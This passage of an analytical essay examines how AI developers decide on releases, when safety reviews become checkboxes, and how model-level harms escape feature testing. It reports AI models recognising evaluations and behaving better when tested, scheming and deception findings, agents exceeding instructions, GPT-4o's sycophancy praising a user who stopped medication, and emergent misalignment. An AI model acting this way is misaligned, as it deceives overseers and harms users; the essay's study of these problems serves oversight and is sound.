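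Short cycles add a further difficulty, because in each sprint the team must ask again what it can ship this time. Many teams hold a "Sprint 0", a preparatory phase in which they can decide which values matter in their field. Gogoll considers this promising but expects its effect to fade as new technical decisions accumulate. The paper therefore proposes recurring "ethical interrupts", pauses that force the team to return to basic questions.

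The proposal is good but incomplete, because Gogoll doesn't specify who can call an interrupt, how often, or whether work stops in the meantime. Without those details, an interrupt could be just another meeting. Hundt and colleagues, who added a pause to Scrum, at least specify who can call it.

### What practitioners report

The model is theoretical, but interviews and surveys, several of which Gogoll draws on, broadly fit it. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues found in 2019 that unclear responsibilities and limited decision rights held practitioners back, as did technical problems. Michael Madaio and colleagues found in 2020 that work on fairness in AI depended on motivated individuals and lasted only where the organisation supported it with routines such as checklists. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus reported in 2023 that engineers who work on one module of a system tend to hold whoever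 supplies or uses that module responsible for harm.

People whose whole job is ethics have similar difficulties. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied employees whom technology companies had asked to bring AI ethics into product development. These employees had to compete for attention with product launches and performance metrics. They had little formal power, so they relied on personal influence and charisma and often took considerable personal risks, which may be especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds. This suggests that informal organisations may not be kinder to ethical objections, because without formal structure the outcome depends on who is persuasive and who can risk making enemies.

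The most direct evidence about the power to act comes from *It's about power*, a 2023 study by Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb. They surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns the engineers had identified themselves. These ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist. Job insecurity and company incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even relatively powerful ones often couldn't resolve their concerns. The study recommends helping engineers build collective power, because helping them identify problems is not enough.

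In *Power and Play* (2024), three corporate teams and one activist team played a game that provokes discussion of AI ethics, then answered questions about their ordinary discussions at work. The game was unlikely to change products directly, though it might help people find allies. Whether people felt free to criticise depended on power relations within the group and on ideas of what was in "scope". In Scrum, a sprint goal defines what the team is working on, so a doubt about the whole product is easy to rule out of scope.

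All of this evidence is self-reported, and people with a grievance may be more willing to give interviews. None of the studies followed a set of concerns from start to finish to count how many changed a decision. They also cover the software industry in general. But they all found that people who are aware of a problem often lack the power to do anything about it, which bears on the case for agile teams.

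### Who can stop a release at a frontier developer

At OpenAI, the people closest to the evidence advise the executives, who make the decisions. The *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, has a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommend safeguards. The group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the "final decisions" and can reject its guidance.

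The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits above the company's executives. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. Fortune (2025) describes the four-person panel as having the authority to halt releases it finds unsafe, and reports that its role became more important when regulators in California and Delaware dealt with the company's restructuring. The 2024 wording leaves some doubt about whether the committee can act without the rest of the board. Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, so it gets this information from the people whose decisions it may have to overrule.

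OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a rule that the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework describes deciding whether the risk is acceptable as a holistic judgement based on all the evidence. The staff around that judgement have changed. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the head of safety systems and the head of ethics among several recent departures. Such departures don't change who has the formal right to make decisions, but the remaining staff lose colleagues who knew whom to convince.

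A month later, concerns from researchers did hold back a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

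This episode is the best public counterexample to a pessimistic reading of Gogoll. Researchers noticed a problem, others believed them, and the company gave up an October release. The researchers had test results, which probably made them easier to believe. Expert testers who had only an uneasy feeling about a GPT-4o update had not prevented its launch. But the episode doesn't show that the researchers had any power of their own, because their concerns matched what the leadership already wanted to do. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after AI agents exceeded their instructions, and its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown. A harder test would be a case in which staff objected to a release that executives were determined to launch.

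Jackson approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it. So far, outside pressure has been informal. A request from the White House is hard to ignore, but it doesn't have the force of an order. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind before a release.

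Anthropic gives one safety official a formal role in the decision. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment that follows from it. The policy doesn't include a procedure for cases where the two disagree.

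The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. The trust can also demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. The board and the trust both receive the internal criticism along with the report, so they can take up an objection that failed to convince the chief executive.

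Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the points where someone can veto a big advance are among the few commitments that matter. Because Anthropic can rewrite the rest at any time, he writes, the whole arrangement depends on trusting the company. This seems right, and it applies to OpenAI's frameworks too.

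The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allow general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after a corporate governance body within Google has found the safety case adequate. There seems to be no public account of who can overrule these committees or whether they have ever refused a release.

None of the three companies gives a development team the right to stop a release. This is defensible, since a veto for every team would let any one of them block a model for a bad reason. But it means that even when a team has a flat hierarchy, the company makes release decisions at a much higher level.

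### Protection for employees who object

If employees can't stop a release, the next best thing is to be able to object without losing their jobs. Anthropic has published the more detailed rules for this. Staff can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously and can choose between recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate reports, protect people from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements won't stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

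The reporting channel is for breaches of the policy. An engineer who believes the company is about to release a dangerous model without breaking any rules therefore has nothing to report, but can still criticise the Risk Report. Access to the complete report has also narrowed a little. All staff with regular clearance could previously read it, but since July 2026 Anthropic has had to share it with at least 200 employees and give the others a version with minimal redactions. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some details. These are fair reasons, but fewer people can now spot an omission.

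OpenAI's framework lists escalation by employees as one way of detecting safety incidents but leaves their protection to other policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, one of the laws the framework is meant to satisfy, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The ban on retaliation protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This covers a model's evaluators, but perhaps not a product engineer who happens to notice something odd in the code. That engineer may have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

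### When agents write the code

Gogoll's account depends on the assumption that some developer knows what the code does, which is becoming weaker. The engineers on the OpenAI product built with Codex, for example, wrote none of its code. If an agent writes code that keeps deleted data for 72 hours, that fact is in the repository, but there may be nobody who knows it. In the model's terms, nobody can then see the relation between that fact and the patients it endangers, and neither training nor psychological safety can help people raise a problem they don't know about.

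A human developer's knowledge, however, is often tacit and leaves the company when the developer does, whereas agents produce logs that others can search. An AI reviewer could read the whole insurance pipeline, the legal advice and the marketing material, which no employee had the time or access to do. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development activities and have AI analyse them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models. If this works, it could reduce dispersal more than any meeting has.

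If AI agents could raise concerns, managers would have to decide how much weight to give a warning from a system that may also raise many false alarms, and how far to trust the absence of a warning. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company must consider whether they have manipulated the evidence. An agent also has no protected channel to the board and can't resign in protest, as some human employees have. Unless a company gives someone the job of understanding what its agents have built, there may be nobody at a sprint review who knows enough about the code to object, even if the team is flat and its members feel safe speaking up.

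## What makes a safety review a checkbox

A safety review is a checkbox if the team completes it but no result could change the release decision. This can happen even when competent people review every release. A company can test for this by listing every result the review could produce and asking whether it would do the same thing after each one.

A company can pass this counterfactual test without having cancelled anything, because a review that has approved every release so far may still be able to stop the next one. Smaller changes to a release also count, such as adding a safeguard or limiting who gets access.

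A safety review can be a checkbox for some harms and not others. The clinic might send its booking app back after a poor result on password security, so the review is real for that harm. But if nobody checks how long the app keeps deleted data, the review is a checkbox for that harm, because the result will be the same whether the app keeps the data for 72 hours or ten years. Similarly, OpenAI's tests for malicious use couldn't detect the flattery in the GPT-4o update that the company later regretted, because a model that flatters its users can do well on them.

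Other reviews detect the problem, but the result doesn't reach anyone who can act on it. A tester may report a problem accurately to a manager who can reword a warning but can't move the launch date. A result that arrives after an irreversible release can't change the decision to release either.

In the failure that is hardest to notice, the tests work and the person with authority to stop the release reads and believes the results, but would stop it only on stronger evidence than the review can ever supply.

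### An informative review that changes nothing

Suppose that 5% of a company's releases are harmful. The company's review flags 60% of the harmful releases and, by mistake, 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 releases, the numbers come out like this:

| Result | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
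| All releases | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A flag raises the estimated probability of harm almost fivefold, and the absence of a flag cuts it by more than half. Most people would call this review useful, but if the developer stops a release only when the probability of harm is above 50%, even a flag doesn't raise it far enough. All 1,000 releases go ahead, including the 30 harmful ones that the review flagged.

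Better detection alone would not solve this. Even if the review caught all 50 harmful releases, it would still flag 95 harmless ones, so only about 34% of flagged releases would be harmful. To reach 50% with the original detection rate, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 3%.

Alternatively, the company could lower the bar. Where the bar should be depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a release is harmful, *B* the gain from a harmless release, and *L* the loss from a harmful one. Stopping is better when

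*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

A bar of 50% makes sense if *L* and *B* are equal. That might be true of a bug that sends some patients a reminder twice, but it is hard to defend for a harm that kills people. In this example, a flag is a good enough reason to stop once the loss from a harmful release is more than about 3.2 times the benefit of a harmless one. A company that counts only its own losses will set the bar too high, because it leaves out harm to other people.

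A review also makes no difference if the developer's bar, the highest chance of harm it will accept, is too low. A developer that accepts at most a 1% chance of harm would hold back every release, whether or not the review flagged it. This review can affect whether the developer releases or stops only if the bar is between 2.3% and 24%.

Two reviews together may stop a release that neither would stop alone. Suppose the company runs a second test on the 125 flagged releases, with the same accuracy and independent errors. On average it flags 18 of the 30 harmful ones and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones, so the probability of harm after two flags is about 65%. A developer with a 50% bar would now stop the release. The first review is therefore more than a checkbox, because it determines which releases get the second test. The gain is smaller if both tests tend to make the same mistakes.

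Executives rarely work with an explicit probability, and some would say they judge all the evidence together. They should still be able to say before a test which results would make them delay or change the release. If they can't name any, that suggests the review is a checkbox.

Outsiders can also learn from the record. The review in the example should flag one release in eight, so 40 releases in a row would pass without a flag only about once in 200 times. A company with such a record either has much safer products than it assumed or has a review that doesn't work as described.

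### Why a useless review can be reassuring

A safety review can affect what people believe even when it changes nothing else. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people unwarranted assurance. "Probative" means helping to prove a point. They find probative blindness both in accidents, with hindsight, and in everyday safety work.

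Probative blindness is a mistake about evidence, whereas a checkbox review is one that has no effect on a decision, and a company can have one without the other. The developer with the 50% bar may know that a flagged release has a 24% chance of being harmful, in which case it is reckless but not blind. The clinic is blind if it takes a pass as proof that the app handles deleted data properly when nobody has checked. Such a review may be worse than none, because people who feel reassured have less reason to keep looking.

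Andrew Rae made a related point in a 2014 mailing-list message, *Safety Cases*. He wrote that quantitative analysis directly improves safety only when it reveals issues that lead to changes in design or operation, and that otherwise it is "evidence without improvement". This is slightly too strict as a standard for reviews, because a sound test that clears a safe product still serves its purpose if a bad result would have led to a different outcome.

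The same worry applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", an exercise that merely confirms what a company has already decided. In its view, much of the work on frontier AI risks this by concentrating on the moment of deployment. The developer then argues that its system is safe because it tested the system and found nothing wrong.

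Feakins and colleagues compare safety cases for AI with those in aerospace. Engineers test how a bird strike affects an engine, but the case for the engine's safety also rests on choices they made throughout its design. For an AI model, similar choices would include what to leave out of the training data. If developers start the safety case after training, they can no longer change those choices at a reasonable cost.

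This is a strong argument for starting early, but an early start doesn't guarantee that the safety case will be used. A team can keep one up to date for years without anyone consulting it, and engineers were already calling such documents "shelf-ware" in 2008. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, throughout development. That answers part of the objection, but an author whose employer wants to launch is still tempted to look mainly for evidence that the system is safe.

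Companies have reasons to keep a review even if it doesn't affect their products. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many formal structures exist because society expects them. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. When the expected structure doesn't suit the work, the organisation separates the two, which sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan write that it then relies on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

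A company can sincerely set up an ethics discussion in every sprint and describe it to investors and regulators without ever checking whether the discussion has changed a product. It might even prefer not to check, since it could find that the discussion has no effect. The theory explains how an empty review can last for years, but it doesn't help identify one, because an effective review also makes a company look responsible. Telling them apart requires looking at what happens after a review produces a bad result.

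### The surgical checklist

Medicine has the best evidence on how a short, repeated safety check works in practice. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before leaving the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has received any antibiotics needed.

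*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. Britain's National Health Service launched a national programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

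Surgical checklists had disappointing results in Ontario. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and complications hardly changed. No hospital had a statistically significant fall in deaths.

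A trial in two Norwegian hospitals was more encouraging. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start using the checklist at different times, in random order. This makes it easier to separate the checklist's effect from other changes over time. *The Great Checklist Debate* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2015) reports that complications fell by 8.4 percentage points and the average hospital stay by 0.8 days, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

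| Study | Setting | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals in 8 cities | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 hospitals in Norway | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% |

In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist failed because it "was not actually used". Ticking a box doesn't reduce complications unless staff also do what the item requires. If a hospital demands a completed form, whoever is responsible for it will complete it. Leape also noticed that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used a standard version unchanged, which suggested that their teams had never worked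 out how to fit it into their own routines.

Urbach and colleagues reply that their critics assumed the checklist was used poorly and hardly considered that it might not work. They point out that the early results were suspiciously good, since halving deaths was more than the items on the list could achieve even in combination, and earlier estimates suggested that perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. Staff are also more likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only patients with a completed checklist will make the checklist look more effective than it is.

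Both sides have a point. The Ontario figures rule out anything close to a halving of deaths, but their margin of error allows a fall of about a fifth. The small difference, if real, meant roughly 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the later period. Leape had no direct observations of Ontario's surgical teams.

Researchers elsewhere have since compared records with practice. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* used video of 45 gynaecological operations in a single operating room and found that the team held the first two pauses every time and the last one in 80% of operations. But the team completed only 47% of the checklist items, while the patients' records showed 89%. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* found that a Canadian teaching hospital based its reports on a separate compliance form and not on the checklist itself. Turley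 and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, discuss a similar difference between reported and observed use in a Belgian surgical team.

All of this makes Ontario's compliance figures hard to trust, though it doesn't prove what went wrong there. In the first half of 2013, almost all of 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, so the figures can't help anyone find the teams that need attention.

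A checklist may also need other measures to support it, as a programme in Michigan shows. Peter Pronovost's team worked with 108 intensive care units to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Staff received training, a cart with the necessary supplies, and regular figures on infections in their unit. Except in emergencies, someone also stopped clinicians who were not following the steps. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The Incidental Economist stresses that the checklist was only one component. The power to interrupt a procedure matters most here, because it gave a missed step an immediate consequence.

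The surgical studies differ in their patients and methods as well as in how people used the checklist, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from how it was used. They are still a good reason to be sceptical of a software company that reports only how many sprints included an ethics discussion.

### From fairness checklists to Meta's questionnaires

AI companies have tried checklists too. Madaio and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners for a 2020 study of fairness in AI. They found it could strengthen the position of employees who were already pressing for fairness. But they warned that people might misuse a checklist that didn't fit their needs, and that its success would depend heavily on the organisation's culture. The study didn't test whether the checklist made any product fairer, so it is better evidence of what practitioners want than of whether checklists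 work.

Meta has gone further in making reviews routine. For years, human reviewers assessed the risks of new features, and product teams needed their approval before releasing an update. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

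Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. Documents NPR had seen suggested that the company was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 according to *The New York Times*. The company told staff it had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process.

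An automated review can be more than a checkbox if it imposes a requirement that the team must meet before launch, because meeting it changes the product. Automation may even improve the review of routine questions, since software applies the same rule every time. Human reviewers with hundreds of cases to clear can also approve them without much thought.

The process's main weakness is its reliance on the product team for both the description at the start and the confirmation at the end. Developers who see the clinic app's 72-hour delay as a performance setting won't mention it under privacy, so no privacy rule will apply. The questionnaire also helps determine whether a person reviews the project, so an incomplete answer can keep the project from a reviewer who might have noticed the omission. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier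 self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

To find out how serious the problem is, Meta could have people review a random sample of the projects that the system approved, without showing them the automated decision, and publish how often they disagreed with it. It could also submit a few invented projects with known faults and count how many the system approved. NPR reported that Meta audits automated decisions, but outsiders can be reassured by those audits only if they can see the results.

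### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better in tests than elsewhere, passing the test is weaker evidence that it is safe.

Suppose that the harmful model in the worked example recognises nine tests in ten and then behaves exactly like a harmless one. In those nine tests, the review flags it 10% of the time, the same rate as for harmless models. In the tenth, the review still flags it 60% of the time. The detection rate therefore falls from 60% to 15%. A pass now lowers the probability of harm from 5% to about 4.7%, instead of 2.3%, and a flag raises it to only about 7%. A developer who stops when the probability of harm is above 20% would have acted on a flag before but will now ignore it, so the review has become a checkbox even though its procedure and the developer's threshold have not changed.

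In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that one new model considered in nearly all cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, so testers can't assume that a model suspects nothing just because it doesn't mention a suspicion.

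A test can still be useful when a model suspects it is being tested. The model may behave as it would have anyway, or it may be just as suspicious during real work, in which case its good behaviour could carry over. The test misleads when the model can tell tests from real work and acts differently, so testers also need to know how often it suspects a test in ordinary use.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims. Scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues cite this as an example of risk reduction and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But OpenAI and Apollo also found that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested. Part of the fall may therefore be specific to tests, and the remaining risk in real use could be higher than 1%.

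A company could try to compensate by blocking a release on every flag, however weak. In the original example, that policy blocked about three harmless releases for each harmful one. With a model that recognises nine tests in ten, the policy would block about thirteen harmless releases for each harmful one.

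## Harms of a feature and harms of a model

Even a sound test with a sensible threshold misses a harm if the team applies it to the wrong thing. In a sprint, a team mostly tests the feature it has just built, but some harms come from the underlying trained model.

A feature-level harm comes from a single function of a product, and developers can remove it by changing that function. For example, a developer can fix the clinic app's 72-hour delay in deleting data by changing the code responsible, without affecting appointment search. A model-level harm arises from a trained model's general abilities or dispositions and appears across its uses. A sycophantic chatbot, for example, tends to tell people what they want to hear, whether they ask about a business plan, a rash or a poem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that no single feature or button turns this tendency on or off.

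A feature-level harm fits easily into a backlog because someone owns the function and can say when it is fixed, whereas a model-level harm has no obvious owner. To tell them apart, a team can switch the function off and see whether the harm stops, then look for the same harm where nobody is using the function. The results are not always clear.

### Memory and goblins

A memory function saves information about a user and feeds it into later conversations. The information has an effect only when a model reads it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested that effect in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked the model a question on the same subject. They counted how often the model adopted the user's mistake on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 with three commercial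 memory systems.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The full conversation did far less damage, even though it contains everything in the notes. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way these systems extract notes, which keeps the user's claim and drops the correction. With Mem0, the rate hardly changed depending on whether the assistant had originally supported or criticised the moral misconception, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction.

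By the definition, this is a feature-level harm, since switching memory off removes it and better notes reduce it. But a team that checked only whether the memory function remembered things correctly would have missed it. The harm also depends on the model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested five models on personal advice, using data from two weeks of real chatbot use by 38 students. Memory profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers 45% more sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4's 33%, but produced no significant change in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. A company can therefore repair the harm by changing the feature, but it has to test the feature and the model together, and test again whenever either changes.

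A feature can also have a lasting effect on the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. The company had offered a "Nerdy" personality and, without noticing, had rewarded metaphors about creatures when training it. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. This looks like a feature-level problem, and OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026.

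But the habit had already spread. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it discovered the cause, and it found many examples in that model's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor did. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but if a feature's training rewarded something dangerous, that behavior could spread in the same way, and removing the feature would no longer be enough to stop it.

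### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented model-level failure at a frontier developer is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI launched despite its testers' unease. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It joined several others, such as correctness and safety, whose relative weights shape the result of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model even more agreeable.

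The ratings can't be the whole explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and found that, overall, it increased from the base model to the final model in every family tested on opinion questions. Emotional validation already rose sharply at supervised fine-tuning. Removing the thumbs signal would therefore not have produced a model free of flattery.

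*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one that did best in A/B tests was known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day. The automated evaluations before launch also looked good. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

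The accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference still matters because failing to identify the problem, as in OpenAI's account, needs a different remedy from identifying it but giving the warning too little weight, as in the employees' account.

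OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and completed it on Friday. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behavior was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

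The system prompt may have been part of the cause. A hacker who claimed to have extracted the original prompt said it told the model to "match the user's vibe" (Fortune, 2025). A company can edit such an instruction within minutes, as it would a feature. OpenAI says the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but the company still had to replace the model.

OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one exchange that Georgetown Law describes, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

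The rollback solved only part of the problem, because it restored a version from late March, known as GG, that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. In ordinary software, a team can often withdraw one bad feature and keep the rest of the release, but OpenAI had no quick way to remove GG's flattery while keeping those improvements.

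### What OpenAI changed, and whether it lasted

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. This was its most important promise, because a review that can't block a launch is only a formality. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had expected this update to be subtle, and concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". If that is right, a company can't safely base how much it tests a model on how much it thinks the model has changed.

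The evidence on whether the changes lasted is mixed. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. That autumn the company created new evaluations for mental health and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and by GPT-5.1 it was including them in its safety review before deployment. It also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in real use.

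The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best sign that a model's behaviour can now hold up a launch at OpenAI. The tests are now routine, but outsiders still can't see what score would stop a release.

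### Why increments do not add up

Agile development relies on being able to check work in pieces. If the clinic app's reminders and its search each pass their tests, they will usually work together, because developers keep their code mostly separate. Developers also rerun the old tests to catch cases where one feature breaks another. A trained model has no such separation, so further training for one purpose can adjust parameters that the model uses for everything else.

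Changes that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. In a simplified example, a model can answer a question honestly or flatteringly, and training favours whichever answer earns more reward. The main signal gives the honest answer a lead of 10 points, and three planned changes would each add 4 points to the flattering one. The honest answer still leads by 6 points with one change and by 2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, so the behaviour flips even though the rewards add up exactly as expected. In real training the shift would be more gradual, so testing one change might reveal a slight increase in flattery, but only if somebody was measuring it.

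Each change that the team can include or leave out doubles the number of possible versions, so ten changes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. One contains no changes and ten contain a single change, so testing each change on its own leaves 1,013 combinations untested. Testing those at one a day would take almost three years.

A company doesn't need to test every combination of changes, because it releases only one. But it should test that one as thoroughly as if it had never tested the parts. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but made the mistake of judging it without a test for the property that had changed. Combining the changes was not in itself a mistake.

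The other combinations matter when the team has to find the cause. Suppose the three harmful changes in the example are among the ten. Testing all 45 pairs would find nothing, since no pair is enough to cause the flattery problem. Testing ten versions that each leave out one change would identify all three, because the problem disappears when any of them is missing. But each version needs its own post-training. At the K2 Team's 13.3 days of running time, ten versions would take over four months if trained one after another. A company with enough chips could train them in parallel, but a two-week sprint would still leave almost no time to evaluate them.

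### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Several changes can interact, but a single narrow change can also affect a model's behavior far outside the subject of that change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

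Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

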